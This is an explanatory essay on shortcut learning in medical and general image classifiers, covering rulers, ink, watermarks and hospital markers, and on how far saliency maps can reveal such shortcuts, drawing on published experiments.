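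Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. The watermark's link to the species in training explained at most 3%. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave the highest ratios, so someone who judged only by the brightness of the watermark in the saliency maps would have suspected the wrong networks. With the alpha-beta rule, the ratio averaged about 3.0 for these networks, 2.0 for the shortcut networks and 1.7 for the networks trained on the balanced collection.

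The 3% figure slightly understates how informative the maps are, because it also includes photographs without a watermark, where there was hardly anything to tell the networks apart. A rough calculation from the means and standard errors in the paper's supplement suggests that, for the watermarked photographs alone, the link to the species explains about 10% to 20% of the variation. That could be enough to compare two groups of networks over hundreds of photographs, but not to judge one network by one map.

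Clark and colleagues attribute most of the effect to salience, meaning that a watermark is bright and has sharp edges. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, as the maps from guided backpropagation did in the randomisation test. To separate brightness from edges, the team reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before.

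With the reversed coding, LRP with the epsilon rule gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A gradient-based version of SHAP did the same, as did integrated gradients for most of the networks. This is probably because these methods multiply by the input. A bright watermark had high values under the normal coding and low values under the reversed one. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, still gave the watermark more importance, so edges probably affect these two methods more.

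They found a similar pattern with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They darkened half of the animal photographs, brightened half of the vehicle photographs, and trained networks on the result. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class, so they had relied heavily on it. Yet four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, even for networks trained on photographs in which brightness did not predict the class.

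### Suppressors and the missing minus sign

A network trained on the balanced collection may have a good reason to use the watermark. Suppose a pixel on a dog's coat has the value x₁ = c + m, where c is the brightness of the coat and m is what the watermark adds. A pixel in the background shows only the watermark, so x₂ = m. If the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, x₂ reveals nothing about the species. But the network can use it to recover the coat:

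f = x₁ − x₂ = c.

The background pixel is a suppressor, like the white ruler under the yellow lamp. With c = 3 and m = 2, the two pixels contribute 5 and −2, and proportional LRP gives them these same scores. The −2 reflects real dependence, since setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 3 to 5, but it does not reflect a learned link between the watermark and a species.

The map alone can't distinguish suppression from a learned link, because a negative score can also come from real evidence against the class. Checking the training data for a link between the watermark and the label helps, and so does adding the watermark to new photographs.

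Suppression was probably not the main reason for the bright watermarks in these experiments. If it had been, the networks trained on the balanced collection should have given higher ratios than the networks trained without watermarks, but they gave lower ones.

### What the cat and dog networks leave open

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score and averaged the three colour channels. This is a common way to display a map, but it discards the direction of the effect. In a shortcut network, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog". In a network trained on the balanced collection, some watermarked pixels might raise the score for "dog" and others lower it, so their signed scores could largely cancel. Absolute values make the two cases look alike, so signed maps might distinguish the networks better. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that taking absolute values also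 exaggerated the similarity of integrated gradients maps in the first randomisation tests.

The experiment also tests what a network has learned, which is different from what its output depends on. The networks trained without watermarks scored an AUROC of 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half the photographs of each species had a watermark, and 0.85 when most of the dog photographs and few of the cat photographs did. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so a map that highlights it may correctly show that the output depends on it, even though the network learned nothing about watermarks. Comparing each photograph's class score with and without the watermark would show how often this happened.

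The experiment also isn't a close copy of the horse study. Clark and colleagues describe the original task as telling horses from cars, when it was to detect 20 classes. They also say that their LRP settings match those behind the original watermark map, but that map came from the Fisher vector classifier, using the epsilon rule with ε = 100 and a "flat" rule that spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The alpha-beta setting they cite, with α = 2 and β = 1, was used for the neural network, whose map did not highlight the tag. The flat rule doesn't multiply relevance by a pixel's brightness, so the effect they found by reversing the colours should not arise in the same way in the original watermark map, though the tag's sharp edges could still have attracted importance.

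Clark and colleagues deliberately used small networks with three convolutional layers and the software's default settings, to match common practice. Other networks or settings might do better. Their result doesn't weaken the conclusion about the horses, which is based on removing and adding the tag. The map was useful there because it showed the researchers which corner to test.

### Models trained without labels

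The horse classifier learned its shortcut from labelled photographs. Many newer systems begin with unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data without class labels. Developers then train small classifiers on the model's output, so one flaw can end up in many products. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). The models had no class score to divide up, so the researchers used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. It scores each pair of regions, one from each picture.

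One of the models was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to text. BiLRP attributed much of the similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks to a logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to each photograph. This intervention changed only the logo, so the drop confirms that the logo affects the predictions. The drop is modest, so the classifier must also have used the trucks.

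In pictures of fish, the maps for CLIP and two other unsupervised models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, marked the people instead of the fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and Kauffmann and colleagues think a person in the middle is an easy feature to match. On photographs that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. This is weaker evidence than the logo test, because the photographs with people may have been harder for other reasons. An ordinary network trained with labels was generally more stable in these comparisons.

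They also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, using chest X-rays from two collections. A classifier trained on its output to detect COVID-19 reached 88.6% accuracy, counting both classes equally. It was right about every X-ray from the older collection, which contained no COVID-19 cases. In the newer and more varied collection, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. BiLRP maps of two pairs of COVID-19 X-rays traced the similarity within each pair to writing on the images. Reliance on writing would help explain the false alarms, but the collections differ in many other ways that could also contribute.

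Their clearest test involved a simple program that looks for defects in factory products. It has photographs u_j of flawless products and gives a new photograph x the anomaly score

f(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²,

which is roughly the squared distance to the most similar flawless product. A high score suggests a defect. For five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, the program did well, with an average F1 score of 0.92. (F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The LRP maps marked the defects, but they also gave some importance to the background. A further analysis traced this to very fine detail in the pictures, which has nothing to do with defects.

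Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths out such fine detail. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The smoother pictures had lower anomaly scores, so more defective products fell below the alarm threshold. The maps had already indicated that fine detail was a weakness, and this change tested that directly.

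The paper claims to be the first to show that such effects are widespread in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in anomaly detection. The 2020 paper compared the maps of several detectors with outlines of the actual defects, and every detector relied on the wrong features in at least some cases. The detectors made different mistakes, and combining the detectors reduced the problem.

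## The ruler beside the mole

The Berlin team found the copyright tag on a saliency map and then tested its effect by adding it to a picture of a car. There is less evidence for the best-known shortcut in medicine, in which a skin-cancer network at Stanford University is said to have learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. A dermatologist on the team told a reporter something close to this, but the article mentions no saliency map and gives no measurement. The solid evidence that such networks react to rulers and ink comes from a group in Heidelberg, which tested a commercial product.

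### What the Stanford team reported

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues described the Stanford network in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017). They took an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases. In the final tests, they compared it with at least 21 dermatologists, using only images with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. Its AUROC was above 0.91 in all three comparisons, and it did better than the average dermatologist.

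Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, later described the ruler problem to The Daily Beast. Dermatologists use a ruler when a mole worries them, and in the team's data they tended to do so, in Novoa's words, "only for lesions that were a cause for concern". According to the article, when an image contained a ruler, "the algorithm was more likely to call a tumor malignant". The article doesn't explain how the team noticed this. It warns that a stray ruler could lead the network to diagnose cancer, but gives no example.

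Even if the observation is accurate, it doesn't show that the network used the rulers. Suppose 60 of 100 test images with a ruler show cancer, and 20 of 100 images without one do. A perfect network that didn't use rulers would classify 60% of the first group as malignant and 20% of the second, so it too would report cancer more often when there was a ruler. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the network's outputs for harmless moles with and without rulers, or adding a ruler to a photograph to see whether the output changes. The team may have done this, but the article doesn't mention it.

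People often cite a letter by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, as the academic source for the story. Three of its five authors had worked on the Stanford network. The letter is a three-page commentary, not a report of an experiment, and it replies to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools. One of those, *Automated Dermatological Diagnosis* by Navarrete-Dechent, Dusza and colleagues (2018), was about a different team's publicly available algorithm. The Stanford images were not publicly available, and *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objects that nobody can reproduce or validate the Stanford results without them. Outsiders also can't check how many of the images contain rulers.

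The published results rule out a stronger, later version of the story, in which the team finds that it has accidentally trained "a ruler detector" instead of a cancer detector. In one test, the network sorted images into nine groups of diseases and averaged 55.4% accuracy across the groups, while two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. A network that responded only to rulers could give just two answers, one for images with a ruler and one for images without. It could therefore be right about at most two of the nine groups, for an average of at most 22%. The Stanford network may well have relied partly on rulers to separate cancers from harmless moles, but it must also have learned a lot about skin.

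### Ink on real skin

Surgeons and dermatologists mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a purple dye. Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested its effect on a neural network's diagnoses in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The network had learned from more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and was approved as a medical device in Europe. The team photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink, then drew on the skin with a surgical marker and photographed them again. They also cropped the ink out of the marked images by hand.

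| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 moles) | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

This intervention has unusually few confounds. The photographs showed real ink on real skin, so the network can't have been reacting to clumsy retouching. The lighting or angle may have differed slightly between the two photographs of each mole, but that is unlikely to explain 41 additional false alarms.

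Comparing the first two rows measures the effect of the ink alone, but the cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only removed the ink, specificity should have returned to about 84%, but it rose to 97%. Cropping also removed hair, shadows and skin around the mole, and it made the mole fill more of the picture. Any of these changes could have helped the network, so the rise from 45.8% to 97.2% can't be attributed to removing the ink alone.

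AUROC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as harmless moles, so most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. If ink added the same amount to every score, AUROC would not change, and the manufacturer could fix the problem by raising the threshold for an alarm. But in a clinic, some moles have ink on them and others don't. Suppose ink adds 0.4 to a lesion's score, and without ink a harmless mole scores 0.2 and a melanoma 0.5. If both have ink, they score 0.6 and 0.9, and a threshold of 0.7 separates them. If only the harmless mole has ink, it scores 0.6 and the melanoma 0.5, and no threshold classifies both correctly. An AUROC of 0.922, measured with ink on every lesion, therefore understates the damage ink could do in practice.

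The team also made heat maps from the plain gradient, and these linked the false alarms to the blue marks. The maps matched the result of the intervention, which would have been just as convincing without them. The maps alone would not have been enough. In the experiments with cats and dogs, the maps highlighted watermarks even in networks trained on images without them, and the Heidelberg team had no network unaffected by ink for comparison.

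Winkler's team suggests that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, so that the network learned to associate the two. That would fit the direction of the effect, but it remains a guess because the training data are proprietary. A network might also react to purple ink because it looks like dark pigment, without having learned anything about ink.

### Six scale bars

Two years later the Heidelberg group did the same for rulers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally inserted scale bars from six manufacturers into images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, making 910 images including the originals. The ink study had the same numbers of moles and melanomas and the same trial registration, so these are probably the same lesions. The network was Moleanalyzer-pro,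 a commercial product trained on more than 150,000 images.

Without a scale bar, the network wrongly called 13 of the 107 harmless moles malignant, a specificity of 87.9%. With four of the six scale bars, it wrongly called between 60 and 107 of them malignant, and specificity fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The number of melanomas it detected hardly changed and never exceeded 22 of 23, so with the worst scale bar it missed at least one melanoma even though it called every harmless mole malignant.

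For two of the scale bars, AUROC also fell significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520, and the second is barely better than chance. The other two harmful bars seem to have mainly raised all the scores, as in the ink example, although a test with only 23 melanomas could miss a moderate fall in AUROC.

The remaining two scale bars caused no significant loss of specificity. If the network had recognised rulers as rulers, as a dermatologist does, it should have treated all six alike. It evidently responded to something that only some of the designs have, perhaps their colour, thickness or line spacing, so it is inaccurate to say that it simply associated rulers with cancer. A clinic that tested its software with one of the two harmless bars would have concluded that rulers were safe.

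Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, report that the Heidelberg group checked whether the pasting itself mattered and found no significant difference between digital scale bars and real rulers on the skin. The two harmless bars were also pasted in, which is further evidence that pasting did not cause the effect. The Heidelberg study covers only one product, so it does not establish how many skin-cancer networks have this fault, or whether the Stanford network did.

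### Networks that never see the mole

Rulers and ink are the cues that people notice. A group at the University of Campinas in Brazil took a different approach and asked how much a network could learn about a mole from everything except the mole. They covered the lesions in dermoscopic images and trained new networks on what was left. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, report the results of that 2019 experiment next to a new version, in which they also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. All the images came from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and the numbers are AUROCs:

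| What the network saw | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Only the skin, with the lesion hidden | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| A black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| A black box over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With at least 70% of the image covered, including the lesion, the networks still scored 0.711, well above chance. They scored 0.715 on images from a second collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. People often cite this experiment as proof that skin-cancer networks rely on rulers and ink.

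The result in the right-hand column may have a less dramatic explanation. With both the lesion and its background removed, the images showed little more than the size and position of the black box, yet the network still reached an AUROC of 0.670. Larger lesions had larger boxes, so the network could still judge size. Bissoto and colleagues found signs of this when they checked which images the networks treated as similar. Networks trained on images with boxes grouped them mainly by lesion size and position. Dermatologists also use size, but it is unreliable in these collections because the images are not all at the same scale.

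The background contains some information about the diagnosis, since removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.771 to 0.670 in one row and from 0.711 to 0.598 in the next. But these were new networks with nothing else to learn from. A network trained with the lesion visible might ignore the background, so these results don't show that it uses the background, just as the retraining test ROAR can't show which features an existing network uses. In the top row, where the lesion was visible, replacing the background lowered the AUROC by about half as much.

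To find out what in the background was informative, Bissoto and colleagues checked 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas for seven kinds of artefact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. A network might combine several weak cues, but they think it more likely that it relies on things people can't see, such as slight differences between cameras.

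That result seems at odds with the Stanford story but doesn't contradict it, because the Stanford images also came from many other sources. How often rulers appear beside malignant lesions depends on the clinic's habits. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, counted artefacts in the larger 2019 ISIC collection and found ruler marks in 3,445 of its 25,331 images, ink in 621 and dark corners in 9,187. A network trained on this collection would have many rulers to learn from, but the totals aren't broken down by diagnosis, so we can't tell from them whether a ruler predicts the diagnosis there.

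Networks can detect rulers. A network that Bissoto and colleagues trained to do this reached an AUROC of 0.982, and 0.881 with 90% of the pixels hidden. On the Atlas images, its AUROC with all pixels visible fell to 0.703. Rulers may look different from one collection to another, which would also explain why only some of the Heidelberg scale bars did harm.

They also looked at what an ordinary network, trained on complete images, had learned. Saliency maps were little help because guided backpropagation did not work with their complex network and the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse. They had doubts about occlusion as well, since a blur might not change the network's output and a solid colour might distort it. So they picked an image with a particular artefact and retrieved the images that the network represented most similarly. For an image with dark corners, these included images without them.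 The network seemed to respond to oval outlines in general, whether these came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. A viewer could not have inferred this from a map that highlighted the dark corners.

### Teaching a network to ignore rulers

If a network uses rulers, a clinic could ban them from its photographs, as the Heidelberg group recommends. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei consider it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits, and instead tried to stop the network from using rulers, with two methods that other researchers had developed for different kinds of bias.

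Both methods split the network. Its lower layers turn the image into a list of features, and two small classifiers use that list. One predicts the diagnosis and the other predicts whether the image contains a ruler. In the first method, Learning Not to Learn, the ruler classifier tries to do its job well while the lower layers try to make it fail. The trick is to reverse a sign. Leaving out a further term, each training step changes the weights θ of the lower layers by

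−η × (∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − μ × ∂L_ruler/∂θ),

where L_diagnosis and L_ruler are the errors of the two classifiers, η is the step size and μ sets the strength of the effect. The lower layers therefore move towards features that help with the diagnosis but contain no trace of the ruler.

The second method, Turning a Blind Eye, rewards the lower layers for leaving the ruler classifier undecided. If p is the predicted probability of a ruler, it adds the penalty

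−½ × [log p + log(1 − p)].

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at p = 0.9. A third version combines this penalty with the reversed sign.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei couldn't get the Heidelberg network or its training data, so they created the problem themselves. From 35,574 ISIC images they removed the harmless lesions with rulers and added 18 altered copies of every malignant one with a ruler. They did the same for ink, with 20 copies. Then they tested the networks on the 130 Heidelberg lesions, using the original photographs with ink and adding the rulers digitally. They trained every network six times, and the average AUROCs were:

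| Training method | No ruler | With ruler | No ink | With ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.997 | 0.874 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Combination | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.949 |

The combination removed about three quarters of the harm from rulers and did not worsen performance on images without them. Learning Not to Learn was the best method for ink but the worst of the three for rulers, and no method removed the effect completely. Because the researchers had planted the association, they knew that the network had learned it and which images contained the cue. A developer with an ordinary image collection would first have to label every ruler by hand without knowing whether the effort was worthwhile.

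Bissoto and colleagues had less success in 2020, when they tried to remove all seven artefacts at once with Learning Not to Learn. They built "trap sets", in which the artefacts predict malignancy in the training images and the opposite in the test images. A small network, ResNet-18, scored 0.447 on the trap test after ordinary training, so it had learned to rely on the misleading artefacts. Unlearning raised this to 0.514, which is still chance. Replacing the background with the average image worked better, giving 0.624. A larger network scored only slightly higher than ResNet-18 after unlearning, at 0.545.

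Unlearning improved the small network's results on the Atlas, from 0.722 to 0.760 on dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 on ordinary photographs. The paper highlights a bigger gain on the ordinary photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, but that figure compares two networks of different designs, so unlearning may not have caused the gain.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that seven ruler-style classifiers in one network interfere with each other. This is possible, but nobody tested the seven separately. The trap sets were also a much harder test, because they reversed several associations at once.

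The same methods give some evidence that cameras are a hidden cue. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained a network to forget which instrument took an image, using the image's size as a stand-in for the instrument. A method called Turning a Blind Eye raised their main network's AUROC from 0.768 to 0.857 on a set of Korean clinical photographs, and from 0.853 to 0.908 on a public benchmark of dermoscopic images. But with ResNet-101, another common network, it lowered the AUROC on all five test sets. A saliency map could hardly have suggested the camera cue, because a camera's slight colour cast or sharpness affects every pixel.

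### Averaging the maps of hundreds of inked lesions

So far the maps have played a small part in this case. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, tried to make them more useful by combining the maps of many photographs into one number. They had 12,563 photographs in seven classes of skin lesion, about two thirds of them with ink, and set aside a tenth for validation. Software outlined the ink in each photograph, and the average importance score of the inked pixels was

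m = (1/|A|) × Σ g_p,

where A is the set of inked pixels and g_p is the score of pixel p. They averaged m over all validation photographs of each diagnosis, using Grad-CAM and a variant of the gradient multiplied by the input.

The study is valuable because the team knew how biased the training data were. In the original collection, ink appeared on 48% of harmless moles, 58% of melanomas and 76% of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by the sun). The team trained a second network on photographs chosen so that ink appeared in 66% of the images for each diagnosis, and a third only on photographs with ink. Ink could not help predict the diagnosis in either of these two collections. If the maps can reveal a learned shortcut, the importance of ink should differ between diagnoses for the first network and be fairly even for the others.

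The variance between diagnoses fell from 0.007 for the first network to 0.003 for the second, but the drop was not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Even averaged over a whole validation set, the maps could not reliably distinguish a network with a known bias in its training data from one without. Summarising the maps by counting how many of the highest-scoring pixels are on ink gave results that looked similar for Grad-CAM but not for the other method.

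The first network's maps gave ink the most importance for melanomas, and possibly for harmless moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). Oddly, these three diagnoses had the lowest rates of ink in the training data. If the maps had reflected a learned link between ink and diagnosis, ink should have mattered most for actinic keratoses. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network confuses ink with dark pigment, which is typical of all three, and say that this needs testing. If they are right, the network does depend on ink, but not because it learned to associate ink with a diagnosis.

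They also checked whether high scores on ink predict mistakes. They started with the photographs whose ink had the lowest scores, added the rest step by step, and tracked the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell for most diagnoses, with a rank correlation of −0.889, but rose for melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses, with a correlation of 0.806. This would be expected if ink makes the network more likely to predict those two diagnoses. However, the correlations overstate the relationship because each step includes all the photographs from the steps before. With all diagnoses combined, two of the four combinations of map and summary did not predict mistakes at all.

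The researchers separated the networks more clearly with a direct test, in which they replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour and ran the networks again. The first network kept its original answer for 52% of the photographs, even though the lesion was gone. The second network, trained with ink equally common in every diagnosis, switched to the catch-all answer "Other" for 79% of them. These pictures are very unlike the training data, so the exact percentages mean little, but the two networks reacted very differently to the same pictures.

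### A ruler on the map

Researchers still draw strong conclusions from single maps. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* prints one that highlights a marker beside a lesion and calls this "the unmistakable sign of overfitting". Overfitting is the wrong word, because a network that had learned to use markers as a shortcut would do well on new images from the same clinics. The map also has at least two explanations besides a learned shortcut. The marker may affect the output without the network having learned to associate it with a disease, or the saliency method may tend to highlight markers whatever the network does.

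Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, describe how the second problem arises with rulers. They worked with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images in which a ruler often appears in the upper right corner. They report that Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, consistently highlights this ruler because it responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. They wanted to use the maps to locate the lesions, so they set a rectangle in the upper right corner of the map to zero. The rectangle spans 30% of the map's height and 40% of its width, or 12% of the image.

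The claim about edges is plausible, because a black and white ruler may well produce strong responses in the layer that Grad-CAM uses. But Attia and Mukherjee state it without an experiment, and Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++, so their result about watermarks doesn't support the claim. Attia and Mukherjee also list rulers among the shortcuts that skin-cancer networks use. If that is true of their network, the map was right to highlight the ruler. To decide between these explanations, they could train a second network on images in which rulers are equally common beside melanomas and other lesions. If its maps highlighted rulers just as brightly, edges would be the better explanation.

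The Brazilian experiments are also cited as evidence that classifiers stay accurate when the lesion is covered, and that they rely instead on rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. But Bissoto and colleagues had to train new networks on the covered images to get those results, and when they looked for the artefacts responsible, they found only modest correlations.

Another weakness was that noise too faint to see could noticeably change the area their maps highlighted. They added such noise to 3,000 training images and used the structural similarity index to compare the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The average score was 0.758, but for 744 images, about a quarter, the score was below 0.7, the limit they had set for a stable map.

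How much a highlighted ruler should worry a hospital depends on how often the map highlights rulers when the network doesn't depend on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of skin-cancer networks depend on rulers, and that the map highlights the ruler for 90% of those. If it did so for only 10% of the other networks, a highlighted ruler would raise the probability of dependence from 30% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If it did so for 80% of the other networks, just because rulers have sharp edges, the probability would rise only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or 33%, even though the map would look the same. Two of the six scale bars in Heidelberg caused no significant loss of specificity, and a method that reacts to sharp edges would probably also have highlighted those two.

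## Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Before taking a chest X-ray, a technician places a small metal marker near the edge of the picture to show the patient's left or right side. These markers differ between hospitals, and so does the share of patients with pneumonia. A well-known study found good evidence that pneumonia detectors used information about which hospital an X-ray came from. People often cite the study for its maps highlighting the metal markers, but those maps came from a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital.

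### One detector, three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources:

| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
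| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's figure is so high partly because most of its X-rays show inpatients who were too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that read the hospital's reports also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They tested each version on patients it had not seen, with these AUROCs:

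| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, far above its score at either hospital alone. It was no better at finding pneumonia within a hospital than the networks trained there, so its higher mixed-set score must have come from comparing X-rays across hospitals.

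A program could score well on the mixed test set by identifying only which hospital each X-ray came from. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays did. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore give an AUROC of about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and got 0.861.

The network trained on both hospitals dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the mixed test set had made it look much better than it was. The drop doesn't mean that training on both hospitals made the network worse. It had the highest Indiana score of the three networks, though that ranking is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

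### How a disease rate turns a marker into a shortcut

The odds of pneumonia are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. They are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 for a Mount Sinai X-ray and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 for an NIH one, so knowing only the hospital changes the odds by a factor of about 43.

Now suppose that an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The updated odds are

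odds with the shadow = odds at that hospital × 5.

At Mount Sinai this gives odds of 2.6, or a probability of 72%. At NIH it gives odds of 0.06, or about 6%. Training rewards a network for matching the labels, so it rewards different answers for the same shadow at the two hospitals. The network can only give different answers if something in the image indicates the hospital. A metal marker is well suited to this because it is bright, sharp-edged and different at each hospital. The network can learn to add log 43, or about 3.8, to its log odds whenever it detects a Mount Sinai marker.

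The adjustment is correct for X-rays from these two hospitals, and it will improve the network's score in any test on new patients from them. At a third hospital, a marker that happens to resemble Mount Sinai's would multiply the predicted odds by 43 without justification. This would cause false alarms, as with ink on moles, and healthy patients could rank above sick ones if only some of the X-rays had such a marker.

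Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by changing the disease rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and trained a new network on each:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
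| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had learned from. With unequal rates, its score at those familiar hospitals rose and was clearly higher than its score in Indiana. This shows that the networks used the identity of the hospital, and I would call it the best evidence in the study if it also showed how they recognised the hospital.

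### Where the hospital shows in the picture

To find out how, the team trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The team then drew activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that scores each cell of a 7 by 7 grid for a given class.

In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were enough on their own to name NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no X-ray had fewer than 21 such cells. The markers stood out only after the researchers subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and the average over the picture. The maps then highlighted the corner with the metal marker. So the marker was a strong cue, but cropping it out would probably not have hidden the hospital. (The 36 cells are not 36 separate cues, because each cell draws on a wide area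 of the picture.)

Nobody in the study added markers to X-rays or removed them to see whether the pneumonia detector's output changed, so the claim that it relied on markers is a plausible guess. Kelly and colleagues report in their review that the algorithm learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia, but Zech and colleagues mention this only as something a network could learn.

Even data from a single hospital can contain such cues. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates also differed between the two departments, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's X-rays were archived with light and dark reversed. They noticed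 this only when they looked through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors with two sources of data

In spring 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a network could label an X-ray correctly from any sign of its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks learn.

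DeGrave and his colleagues had to build the networks themselves. He told Physics World that researchers usually publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). The findings therefore apply to close copies of the published detectors.

The first dataset was built in the usual way, with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive ones from an online collection, many of them cut out of figures in scientific papers. The second was meant to be fairer because its 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain, although from different hospitals and years.

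DeGrave and colleagues report that the two groups of networks had average AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the dataset each was trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Simpler networks also did worse on the other dataset. The gap remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had normal-looking lungs, which could have explained the gap.

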